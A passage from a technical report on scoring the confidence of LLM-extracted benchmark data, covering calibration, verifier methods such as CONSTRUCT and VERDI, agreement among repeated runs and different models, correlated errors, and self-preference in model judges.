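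These signals will probably be less useful to benchmark builders who work with research papers. Many of them depend on features of scanned forms, where a blurred digit often causes errors and the total usually sits in the same corner. Results tables in digital papers are legible, and their layout varies from paper to paper. The arithmetic checks and the second reading would still apply.

### Ranking and calibration

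AUROC measures only ranking, that is, whether wrong items tend to score lower than correct ones. Calibration is a different property. A score is calibrated if the numbers match the frequencies, so that 90% of the items scored 0.9 are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps:

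expected calibration error = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share correct in bin − average score in bin|.

A confidence score can be well calibrated without separating correct extractions from incorrect ones, and the reverse is also possible. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a constant score equal to overall accuracy. If 90% of extractions are correct and every one scores 0.9, the calibration error is zero, which is perfect, but reviewers can't use the score to decide which extractions to check.

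In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a leading model to estimate its chances of solving research-level mathematics problems and then to attempt them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its estimates averaged 62%, which would mean about 54 solutions, but it solved 9. The calibration error was 0.513. The model still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved than to those it didn't (AUROC 0.714).

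A review queue needs scores that rank the records. If a team has time to read 170 records out of 1,000, it reads the 170 with the lowest scores, and halving every score would not change which ones those are. Calibration matters when the builder wants to know how many errors remain in the unread records. In this report's opening example, the verifier accepted 830 records, of which 20 were wrong. Calibrated scores for those 830 would average about 0.976, so the builder could estimate the number of silent errors from the scores alone. Overconfident scores would make the estimate too low. Calibration also matters when records scored by different verifiers share a queue, since a 0.8 from one may mean the same as a 0.6 from another.

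Calibration is much easier to repair than ranking. Given a calibration set of items with trusted labels, the builder can measure how often items with a given score are correct and replace the score with that frequency. Kumar did this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never slopes downwards. The calibration error fell from 0.199 to 0.034, while the AUROC barely moved, from 0.928 to 0.926. Because the curve never reverses the order of two items, it cannot fix a score that ranks badly. A builder with some labels should therefore choose the score that ranks best and rescale it afterwards. On ARC-Challenge, for example, Qwen-7B's self-check ranked the answers far better than the average log-probability did, even though its calibration error was worse (0.239 against 0.166).

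The newest models' confidence scores may need less correction. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while the leading models added in July were nearly calibrated and their confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which put 200 questions to 15 models, found that newer models were not always better calibrated and that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Neither paper tested models on extraction.

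### Five checks combined

The scores in the invoice example came from CONSTRUCT, a method Goh and Mueller designed for structured output. It does not need token probabilities or labelled examples. The verifier receives the original instructions, the document, the schema and the completed record, and answers five differently worded prompts. The five calls run in parallel, so the check takes about as long as the slowest call, and the method ignores any call that takes too long.

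Goh and Mueller vary the wording because different prompts miss different errors. When they asked for one rating of the whole record, the verifier tended to overlook mistakes in certain fields. Requiring a rating for every field prevents this, but the model then has to divide its effort among the fields. The last column of the table gives the relative loss in AUROC when they removed each call.

| What the prompt asks for | Scale | What it contributes | Loss if removed |
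|---|---|---|---|
| Argue that the record might be wrong, then rate it as a whole | 0–100 | A document-level score | 4.4% |
| Rate each field strictly | 0–100 | A score for each field | 3.2% |
| Rate each field in words | "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0) | A score for each field | 3.6% |
| List the incorrect fields, then rate the whole | 0–100 | A document-level score, and 0.1 for each listed field and 0.9 for the others | 3.8% |
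| Weigh the evidence for each field, list the incorrect ones, then rate the whole | 0–10 | The same | 5.7% |

A further call of any kind they tried added less than 1%.

The final score for a field is the plain average of its four numbers. If all four calls return a favourable judgement, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95, and in the worked examples most of the correct fields score exactly that. Many good fields therefore tie, which does no harm when fields are reviewed from the lowest score up. The 0.95 is partly a product of the fixed values 0.1 and 0.9, not a measured frequency. Goh and Mueller say they aim to detect errors, not to calibrate the scores.

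#### From fields to the whole record

A record is wrong if any field is wrong, so a single low field score should pull the document-level score down. For the two calls that rate every field, CONSTRUCT combines the ratings with a harmonic mean. With *n* fields scored *S*₁ to *S*ₙ,

harmonic mean = *n* / (1/*S*₁ + 1/*S*₂ + … + 1/*S*ₙ).

Suppose a record has three good fields and one doubtful one, scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.05. The arithmetic mean is 3.00 / 4 = 0.75. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals (about 1.01 + 1.02 + 1.02 + 20 = 23.05), or about 0.17. At a threshold of 0.5, the record would pass under the arithmetic mean but go to a reviewer under the harmonic mean.

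A single low field score lowers the harmonic mean less as records get longer. If 55 fields in a 56-field record score 0.98 and one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is about 0.74. CONSTRUCT then averages its two harmonic means with the three ratings of the whole record. Those ratings may still be low, since two of the prompts require a very low rating if any field is wrong. Even so, for long records it seems safer to send an item to review based on its lowest field score.

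In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, a shopkeeper reports that a customer slipped on a wet floor, and the extractor adds an insured object that isn't in the report. That field scores 0.25 and the other three score 0.95, but the document-level score is 0.64. A threshold of 0.5 on the document-level score would admit this record to the benchmark without review, while the same threshold on field scores would catch the error. An incorrect field can also score above the threshold. In another example, the extractor wrote "NE Northeast" instead of "Northeast", and the field scored 0.75.

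#### How well it detects errors

Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on four datasets:

- **Financial entities:** seven fields, such as companies and sums of money, from business news and filings.
- **Personal information:** 56 fields, such as names and card numbers, from short messages.
- **Insurance claims:** four groups of nested fields from reports that the researchers wrote themselves.
- **Data tables:** seven fields that describe a table, such as its number of rows and the largest value in each column.

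The first two are corrected versions of public datasets. The last requires some computation as well as reading.

GPT-4.1-mini scored the records of all five extractors. On every dataset and for every extractor, CONSTRUCT's document-level score had a higher AUROC than both a single call that rated the whole record and, where available, the average log-probability. For individual fields, a separate call per field beat one call that rated all the fields together, and CONSTRUCT beat both. The paper shows the AUROC values in graphs, not tables. In a company post, *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs*, Goh and Mueller (2025) report a 25% improvement in "precision/recall" over the alternatives.

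They had a commercial interest in the result because both worked at Cleanlab, which sold the method as part of a product called the Trustworthy Language Model. The post presents the same experiments as a test of that product. Northcutt (2026) announced in *Letter from the CEO* that Handshake, a careers network that recruits people to produce training data for AI companies, had acquired Cleanlab in January 2026. The code in Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025) is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect the method.

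The choice of prompts also favours CONSTRUCT. The rival single-call prompts came from a well-known template for judging chatbots, whose criteria include helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. CONSTRUCT's prompts contain instructions to look for wrong, missing and unverifiable values. Some of its lead may therefore come from better instructions, which a builder could put into a single call. The losses in the table suggest that combining the calls also helps modestly.

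CONSTRUCT ranked first among the tested methods both when GPT-4.1-mini scored its own records and when it scored another model's. This does not show whether GPT-4.1-mini scores its own records more leniently. The paper gives no figures for that comparison in its text or appendix, and the graphs could not settle the question because the extractors made different mistakes. GPT-4.1-mini got every field right in 45% of the data-table records and GPT-5 in 76%, so a difference in AUROC might only mean that one model's errors were easier to spot. A proper test would have different verifiers score the same records.

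### Confidence from the verifier's reasoning

VERDI, the method of Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed, gets a score from a single verification call. The prompt asks the verifier to list the claims, check each against the source, and then give a verdict. Afterwards ordinary code, or a small entailment model, goes through the written reasoning and computes three quantities:

- **Step–verdict alignment:** of the reasoning steps that reach a conclusion, the share that agree with the final verdict.
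- **Claim-level margin:** the share of claims on the majority side, so that 1 means all claims came out the same way and 0.5 means an even split.
- **Evidence grounding:** the share of quoted text that really occurs in the source, weighted by length and with some tolerance for inexact copying.

VERDI also counts words, quotations, negations and hedges such as "partially". A logistic regression fitted to labelled verdicts converts all of these features into a probability, so VERDI, unlike CONSTRUCT, needs a calibration set.

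VERDI's score is the probability that the verifier's verdict is correct, not the probability that the extraction is correct. If the verifier answers "unsupported" and VERDI assigns that verdict a probability of 0.9, the extracted value has about a 10% chance of being supported. A builder has to convert the scores this way before sorting a queue of extractions by how likely they are to be correct.

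Qi and colleagues compared VERDI with the token probability of the verdict. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote its answers in a structured format, more than 99% of those probabilities were above 0.999, so they carried almost no information.

| GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, VERDI |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.371 | 0.717 |
| Claims about Wikipedia passages (FEVER) | 0.523 | 0.737 |
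| Claims about biomedical abstracts (SciFact) | 0.511 | 0.910 |

With three open Qwen3.5 models, VERDI scored only 0.56 to 0.70, but token probabilities scored below 0.5 throughout. However, token probabilities scored higher than VERDI (0.912 to 0.806) on one of Indeed's internal tests, which asked whether a generated text contained any claims about the job seeker.

On three of the internal tests, with GPT-5.4-mini as the verifier, having people check only the least certain 18–23% of verdicts would have caught 71–88% of the wrong ones. On the test of whether claims about job seekers were accurate, the remaining verdicts would have been 95% accurate, compared with 83% for all verdicts.

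Qi and colleagues explain this by saying that a mistaken verifier often contradicts itself before reaching its verdict. That seems to be only part of the explanation. On FEVER, the number of negations alone had an AUROC of 0.718, close to the full method's 0.737. On Indeed's internal data, simple counts alone did slightly better than the full method for GPT-4.1-mini (0.843 against 0.832) but worse for GPT-5.4-mini (0.717 against 0.754). These wording habits vary between tasks. A regression fitted to Indeed's data scored 0.517 on the news summaries, close to guessing, so a builder would need labels from the benchmark's own documents.

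Step–verdict alignment should work better when each call checks a single value than when it checks a whole record. If the verifier correctly rejects a ten-field record because one field is wrong, nine of its ten steps favour accepting the record, so the alignment is only 0.1.

None of these signals reveals a wrong verdict when the verifier's steps consistently support it. In 59% of the wrong verdicts on FEVER, at least four-fifths of the steps agreed with the conclusion, and Qi and colleagues think no method that only inspects the finished answer can detect these errors. For example, a verifier that misread the table of Alder and Birch in the same way as the extractor would conclude that Alder scored 84.1, quote that number from the table, and accept the wrong value with high confidence.

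## What does it prove when several extractions agree?

A builder can also get a confidence score without a verifier by running the extraction several times and comparing the results. If five runs all return 95.0 for GPT-4's accuracy on SVAMP, the value looks more reliable than if three return 95.0 and two return 93.7. How much more reliable depends on whether the runs tend to make the same mistakes.

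### Repeating the extraction with one model

Researchers call agreement among repeated outputs of one model self-consistency. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) credits the strategy to Wang and colleagues (2022), who had a model attempt the same reasoning problem many times and kept the most common answer. SelfCheckGPT, a method by Manakul and colleagues (2023), uses agreement to detect errors. It assumes that repeated outputs differ more on fabricated claims than on facts the model learned in training.

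For structured output, the builder runs the extractor several times with some randomness in its choice of words, matches up the records from the different runs, converts the values to a common format, and compares them field by field. Matching can be awkward when a paper reports many results. When Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, tested seven frontier models, Kimi K2.6 returned 3.6 extra entries for each one expected, and even the most economical model returned 1.9. The common format ensures that 95, 95.0 and 95% count as the same value. For free text, an exact comparison is too strict, so *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses an entailment model to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The score for a value is then its share of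 the votes:

confidence = runs that return the value / all runs.

If all five runs return 95.0 for the accuracy, that value scores 1. If four runs return 12 for the number of worked examples and one returns 4, the value 12 scores 0.8.

The system in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* labels each extracted value partly by how many runs agree. A value gets "High" only if all runs agree, either on the same number or on "not reported", and the source states plainly that the number belongs to the right group of patients. If the runs agree but a table header is ambiguous, the label drops to "Medium".

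Voting works well against random errors. If a model misreads a field one time in ten, and its errors in different runs are unrelated, three or more of five runs will be wrong less than 1% of the time. But voting doesn't correct a misreading that the model repeats. If the layout of the Alder and Birch table leads the model to Birch's row every time, all five runs return 84.1 for Alder, and the wrong value gets the highest possible agreement score, 1.

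#### How many errors are repeated

Romanov and colleagues measured how often models repeat their errors. Each model extracted seven fields per measurement from 18 papers on how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein, and did so five times. Across the models, 76.4% of the values were right in all five runs, 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others, and 4.4% were wrong in all five. A builder who accepted only unanimous values would therefore have excluded the unstable 19.2%. Of the values accepted, at most 4.4 in every 80.8, or about 5%, would have been wrong. (The true figure may be lower, because five wrong answers can differ from one another.)

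Taking the majority value helped the erratic models most. Kimi K2.6 averaged 82.5% accuracy over its five runs, while its majority values were 89.0% correct. GPT-5.5 improved only from 95.7% to 96.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve at all.

In a second test, the models judged whether ten articles on brain organoids (small lab-grown versions of brain tissue) met each of 23 reporting criteria. Two scientists did the same, and Romanov and colleagues compared the models' majority answers with the scientists' answers wherever the scientists agreed.

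| Split among five runs of one model | Majority answer matches the scientists |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 93.2% |
| 4–1 | 65.0% |
| 3–2 | 55.2% |

A single dissenting run is a strong warning, since the majority answer is then wrong about a third of the time. But 82% to 93% of answers were unanimous, depending on the model, and there were so many of these that they contained roughly as many errors as the split answers, by a rough estimate. Unanimous answers all have the same score, so reviewers can't use it to find the errors among them.

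Better models may not solve this problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) put science and trivia questions to nine open models of different sizes. They called an error self-consistent if the model gave the same wrong answer in 15 further samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A score based on agreement among samples separated correct answers from inconsistent errors well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, at best about as good as guessing. The models answered from memory, and having a document in the prompt may prevent some of these errors. But if this pattern holds for extraction, repetition will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models get larger.

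#### Merging the runs instead of voting

Researchers can also merge the answers from several runs instead of taking a vote. Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature*, had GPT-4-Turbo answer 11 questions about each of 33 papers, or say that the paper had no relevant information. They compared a single run with three merged runs. In 63% of the 363 cases, the single run agreed with human reviewers on whether the paper had relevant information. The merged runs agreed in 66%.

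That small gain combines two opposite changes. The share of cases where the model missed information the reviewers had found fell from 21% to 15%, but the share where it reported information they had not found rose from 15% to 19%. This makes sense if merging keeps everything any run found. A vote would tend to discard a finding that appears in only one run, so the study is weak evidence about voting. In both set-ups, agreement with the reviewers was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa below 0.10 (zero is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the reviewers were not always right. Spillias and colleagues rechecked 56 doubtful cases and found that the model had answered appropriately in 28, often in more detail than the human.

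#### Changing the prompt between runs

Runs with different prompts might make less similar mistakes. Kumar's invoice system uses two kinds of extraction call. One prompts the model for a particular field and tends to return a value even if the field is absent. The other scans the document and lists whatever values stand out. If the first call returns a value that the second does not list, the system lowers its confidence in that value.

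Wording the two calls differently seems sensible for catching invented values, since different things would lead each call to report a value. It is less clear that new wording corrects a misreading. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving each run a different reasoning strategy did not make a model's errors in competition mathematics less alike.

### Comparing two different models

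If one model keeps choosing the wrong row, a different model may not make the same mistake. *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews* (Khan et al., 2025) tested this with GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Both models extracted 23 variables from reports of clinical trials, and the researchers compared the answers with a human-compiled reference set. The test set had 17 publications and 391 responses from each model.

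| | Models agreed | Models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 342 | 49 |
| Share correct | 94% | GPT-4-turbo 41%, Claude 50% |
| Wrong responses | about 20 | GPT-4-turbo about 29, Claude about 24 |

Disagreement between the models was a strong sign of error. A reviewer who read only the 49 disputed responses, an eighth of the total, would have found about 29 of GPT-4-turbo's errors but missed about 20 more in the responses where the models agreed. As a check on GPT-4-turbo, agreement with Claude therefore had a false acceptance rate of about 41% and a false rejection rate of about 6%.

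GPT-4-turbo and Claude gave the same wrong answer on 20 responses, which chance cannot explain. The published figures imply that GPT-4-turbo was wrong on about 13% of all responses and Claude on about 12%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.5% of responses, or six. Both were actually wrong on about 25, including four or five where their wrong answers differed. The correlation between their errors is therefore roughly 0.46, though this calculation relies on rounded averages.

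Most of the shared errors seem to have been omissions. On the agreed responses, precision was 1.00 and recall was 0.92, which suggests that the models rarely agreed on a false value but fairly often agreed that a value was missing when it was there. Models can easily share an omission because there is only one way to leave a field blank, while there are many ways to get a number wrong. A benchmark builder should probably trust two matching numbers more than two matching blanks.

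Khan and colleagues also showed each model the other's answer to the disputed items. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49, and 76% of those answers were correct. Accepting them without review would halve the review queue but add about six undetected errors to the existing 20.

#### Another model or another run?

Other tests of extraction favour using different models. On the organoid criteria, a vote among five runs of one model matched the scientists 89.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for a vote among three different models and 93.3% for a vote among five. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026) reports that, on yes/no questions about research papers, the combined answer of several models agreed with human labels better than any single model did.

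Agreement among models can also expose errors in the human reference data. When almost all the models in Romanov and colleagues' calcium study disagreed with the reference values, the researchers rechecked those values and found a wrong conversion factor, a wrong temperature and some misplaced magnesium concentrations.

Two models can agree on most fields and still disagree somewhere in most records. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations of teaching, two models agreed on 90.5% of 15,998 fields, but 405 of the 429 studies had at least one disputed field. The review sent the disputes to a third model, and it does not claim that two models are equivalent to two independent human extractors.

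### Double Triangle Annotation

Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, built a benchmark around agreement between models. The documents are the Guides Rosenwald, French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, and the fields include each doctor's name, address and consulting hours. Yi's method has two layers:

1. Two models from different companies read the same page. If they return the same value for a field, the system accepts it. If they differ, a person looks at the page and both values and decides.
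2. A second system, with two other models and another person, processes the same page. If the two systems return the same value, it enters the benchmark. If they differ, a final reviewer decides.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL formed the first pair, and Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 the second. The finished benchmark has 13,595 fields, and each pair agreed on over 85% of the fields it processed. Agreement was that high partly because of which columns of text Yi kept. The models first processed 210 columns and agreed on 75–80% of the fields. Yi then dropped 150 of them, including those with low agreement or an unusual layout. Dropping columns saves labour, but as Yi acknowledges, it may leave the benchmark with the easier material.

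#### The bound on silent errors

Yi argues that few wrong values can pass the first layer. If the models have error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ and their errors are independent, then

P(both wrong) = *e*₁ × *e*₂.

If two models make errors independently, the probability that both are wrong about a field is the product of their error rates. On a test page with about 380 fields, the error rates of Claude and Qwen were 0.087 and 0.044, so the product is 0.087 × 0.044 = 0.0038, or about 0.4%. The probability of a silent error, where both models give the same wrong value, is at most this large, since two wrong values can also differ.

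The calculation has two problems. The first is that Yi treats 0.087 and 0.044 as the shares of fields that are wrong, but they are word error rates, and one wrong word makes a whole address wrong. The models disagreed on 18.4% of the fields on that page. At least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their field error rates must add up to at least 18.4%. The word error rates add up to only 13.1%. If both are scaled up to total 18.4%, the bound doubles to about 0.8%.

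The assumption of independence matters more. If the errors have correlation *r*, then

P(both wrong) = *e*₁*e*₂ + *r* × √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) × *e*₂(1 − *e*₂)).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a mean error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different companies. With Yi's original error rates, this gives

0.0038 + 0.42 × √(0.0794 × 0.0421) = 0.0038 + 0.0243 = 0.0281.

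Both models would be wrong on about 2.8% of fields, seven times the original bound, or about 380 of the 13,595 fields instead of 52. Hossain and colleagues had their models judge which of two responses was better, so their correlation may not apply to reading old directories. The extraction study by Khan and colleagues implies a similar correlation, though. The 2.8% is only an upper limit on silent errors, because the models might give different wrong answers. A random check of 60 agreed fields found no errors, but 60 is too few to distinguish an error rate of 0.4% from one of 2.8%.

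#### An error that passed both layers

Yi multiplies the silent error rates of the two systems, which gives the second layer a much lower bound of roughly 1 field in 27,000, based on published word error rates. But a wrong value passed both layers on the test page of 380 fields. The name "Taibout" is split across two lines, and the models read the faint hyphen as a damaged letter. Claude and Qwen both read "Taitbout", so the first system accepted it. In the second system, Llama also read "Taitbout" but Grok read "Taihout", and the person choosing between them picked "Taitbout". The two systems then matched, so the error went into the final data.

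One error is a small sample, but even one would be very surprising if the bound were right. Yi attributes the error to ambiguous print, which both the models and the person misread. Adding readers helps little when the page causes the error.

The design did catch many other mistakes. The final word error rate on the test page was 0.003, compared with 0.044 for the best single model. The second layer also corrected a mistake by one of the human reviewers, who had left an entire entry blank.

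### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares the answers of over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another, where most questions have nine wrong options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

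Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. Even after allowing for these factors, more accurate models had more similar errors. Some pairs made similar errors for no obvious reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

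These percentages help estimate how many joint errors are silent. If two models are both wrong on 2.8% of Yi's fields and give the same wrong value in 42–60% of those cases, then 1.2–1.7% of the fields contain a silent error. The true share of joint errors that are silent depends on how many plausible wrong values a field has. Khan and colleagues' two models gave the same wrong response in about four out of five of their joint errors, presumably because so many of these responses were blanks.

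When many models share a mistake, adding more models to the vote does not remove it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Tan and colleagues, however, found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. Their criterion is much stricter, because the second model has to repeat the error in all of its samples. The models also wrote their own answers, so they had far more ways to be wrong than on a multiple-choice test. Extraction probably falls between the two, because a table has many wrong cells, but a model is far more likely to pick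 the one next to the right answer than any of the others.

Models can also agree because they interpret the instructions in the same wrong way. *OpenExtract* (2026) compared two researchers and several models on 150 data points from health papers. The researchers had a kappa of 0.925 with each other, while the two larger models had 0.76 and 0.78 with the first researcher. The models tended to agree more with each other than with the humans. The paper attributes this to the researchers' discussions about how to interpret the fields, which they could not fully include in the prompt. If a field's definition is unclear, two models may both choose the most obvious reading and agree on a value the builder did not want.

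### How many independent opinions is a panel worth?

Suppose *n* models are each wrong with probability *e*. If their errors are independent, the share of models that are wrong on an item has a variance of *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*, which shrinks as the panel grows. If the errors have a mean correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The panel therefore has the same variance as a smaller number of independent models:

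effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Hossain and colleagues had ten judges choose the better of two responses. (The judges were five small open models, each with two different prompts.) The mean error correlation was 0.206, so the effective number is

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 10 / 2.85 = 3.5.

Adding judges of the same kind raises the effective number of independent judges only slowly, and that number can never exceed 1/*r*, which is about 4.9 here. For two models with a correlation *r* of 0.42, it is 2 / 1.42, or about 1.4.

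In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to entailment, which is closer to a verifier's task. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used numerical estimation questions and compared repeated answers from one model with answers from different models.

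| Panel | Task | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 answers from one small model | Estimation | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 30 answers from different small models | Estimation | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 9 models from 7 families | Entailment | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 10 judges based on 5 small open models | Preference | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Preference | 0.56 | 1.4 |

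None of these tasks is extraction, and the correlations vary a lot between tasks, so a builder should measure *r* on a calibration set instead of reusing a value from these tasks. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the effective number does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and that 3.5 judges could not replace the ten.

In Kohli's study, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the wrong answers may be debatable, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 annotators as correct, and the annotators were often divided. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the effective number of independent models was only 2.7. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

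#### Choosing the second model

Switching to a different model seems to matter more than whether that model comes from another company. Hossain and colleagues found a mean error correlation of 0.42 among frontier models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli found about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. In the estimation study, using different models instead of repeating one lowered the figure from 0.91 to 0.59, a much larger difference.

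A weaker second model's errors may be less correlated with the extractor's, but it also makes more errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and small open ones. Suppose an extractor is wrong on 5% of fields. If the second model is equally good and the correlation is 0.42, both are wrong on about 2.2% of fields, and at least 5.5% of fields go to review because the models disagree. If the second model is wrong on 30% of fields and the correlation is 0.07, both are still wrong on about 2.2%, but at least 31% of fields go to review, more than five times as many.

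Even a model with a different design can make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For scanned pages, Yi suggests pairing a language model with conventional text-recognition software, which should make different kinds of mistakes, but in Yi's pilot tests the software's output was too noisy for a useful comparison.

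## Do models accept their own errors?

A model that verifies its own extraction is the extreme case of an extractor and a verifier that share errors. When it accepts a wrong value, there are three possible reasons, which discussions of self-verification often conflate. The model may be permissive, accepting most wrong values whoever extracted them. It may prefer answers in its own style, right or wrong. Or it may have a blind spot, so that whatever misled it as the extractor misleads it again as the verifier. Switching to a verifier from another model family should help with a style preference, and also with a blind spot unless the new model shares it, as models from different companies often do. Switching won't reduce permissiveness if the new model is just as permissive.

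An experiment can separate the three if several models both extract and verify. Suppose a model reads the table of Alder and Birch and writes "Alder scores 84.1 on arithmetic", but 84.1 is Birch's accuracy. Another model makes the same mistake in different words. A third finds the right row but copies 79.6 as 76.9. The first model then verifies all three statements against the table without being told which model wrote each one.

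| If the model… | Its own 84.1 | Another model's 84.1 | Another model's 76.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| is permissive | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| prefers its own style | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| has a blind spot | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Real models may do a little of each, so researchers compare acceptance rates over many wrong answers.

Doubts about self-checking go back several model generations. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) summarises two papers from 2024. Huang and colleagues found that models could make their reasoning worse when they tried to correct it without outside feedback, and Panickssery and colleagues found that models recognise and favour their own writing. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concluded that self-correction works in tasks where reliable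 external feedback is available.

### How much of it is self-preference?

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of language models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model to choose between its own answer and another model's. Simply counting how often the model picks its own answer is misleading, because a model that gives better answers should often pick them. Several recent studies therefore look only at cases where the judge's own answer was worse.

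Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this is still not enough. If a model got a question wrong, it probably can't judge other answers to that question well either, and it may vote for its own wrong answer more or less at random. They therefore took out the judge's wrong answer, put in a wrong answer from another model, and asked the judge to vote again:

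self-preference = P(judge votes for its own wrong answer) − P(judge votes for another model's wrong answer).

On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers 35.3% of the vote and other models' wrong answers about 28.8%, so only 6.5 points are self-preference. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, favoured other models' wrong answers over their own. Across 37,448 comparisons on nine datasets, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after subtracting the vote for other models' wrong answers. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment of Panickssery and colleagues on news summaries, the effect disappeared, and GPT-4 was more likely to vote for other models' inferior summaries than for its own.

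The remaining 10.4% is unevenly spread. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B still preferred its own wrong answers by 23.3 points, and most of the Qwen2.5 models did so by 10 to 19 points. Either style or a blind spot could explain this preference, so Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that were wrong in the same way as the judge's. A blind spot should make those answers just as attractive as the judge's own, but the results stayed about the same. This suggests that style is the cause, though the estimates were less precise.

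Self-preference is easier to find when models rank free-form answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight models ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average. Telling the models the source of each answer weakened the effect slightly. But a blind spot would produce the same result, since a judge that shares the misconception behind an answer would rank it higher than judges that don't. The effect also varies a lot between models. In *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers to one set of open-ended questions ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings.

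Guey and Bougault found that models did not favor their own writing in a task where a program could check the answer. They had four mid-priced models write texts with simple constraints, such as using only capital letters. They kept 85 drafts for which the program confirmed that the draft broke a constraint and that a particular edit would fix it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family did so in a new one. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, fewer than the 20.4% rejected by models from another family.

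The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, and Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. Their outsiders also differed in strictness, rejecting between 8.8% and 43.6% of the edits depending on whose drafts they were reviewing. A more basic limitation for verification is that the experiment tested whether a model will accept a correction to its own work. The edit already points to the flaw, whereas a verifier has to find the error without that help.

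### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared same-model, same-family and cross-family verification on a much larger scale. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge. Each model first answered the questions as a solver. Then, as a verifier, it received a question and a proposed answer, reasoned step by step, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt presented every answer as a student's, so the verifier was not told when the answer was its own.

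Their main measure is verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

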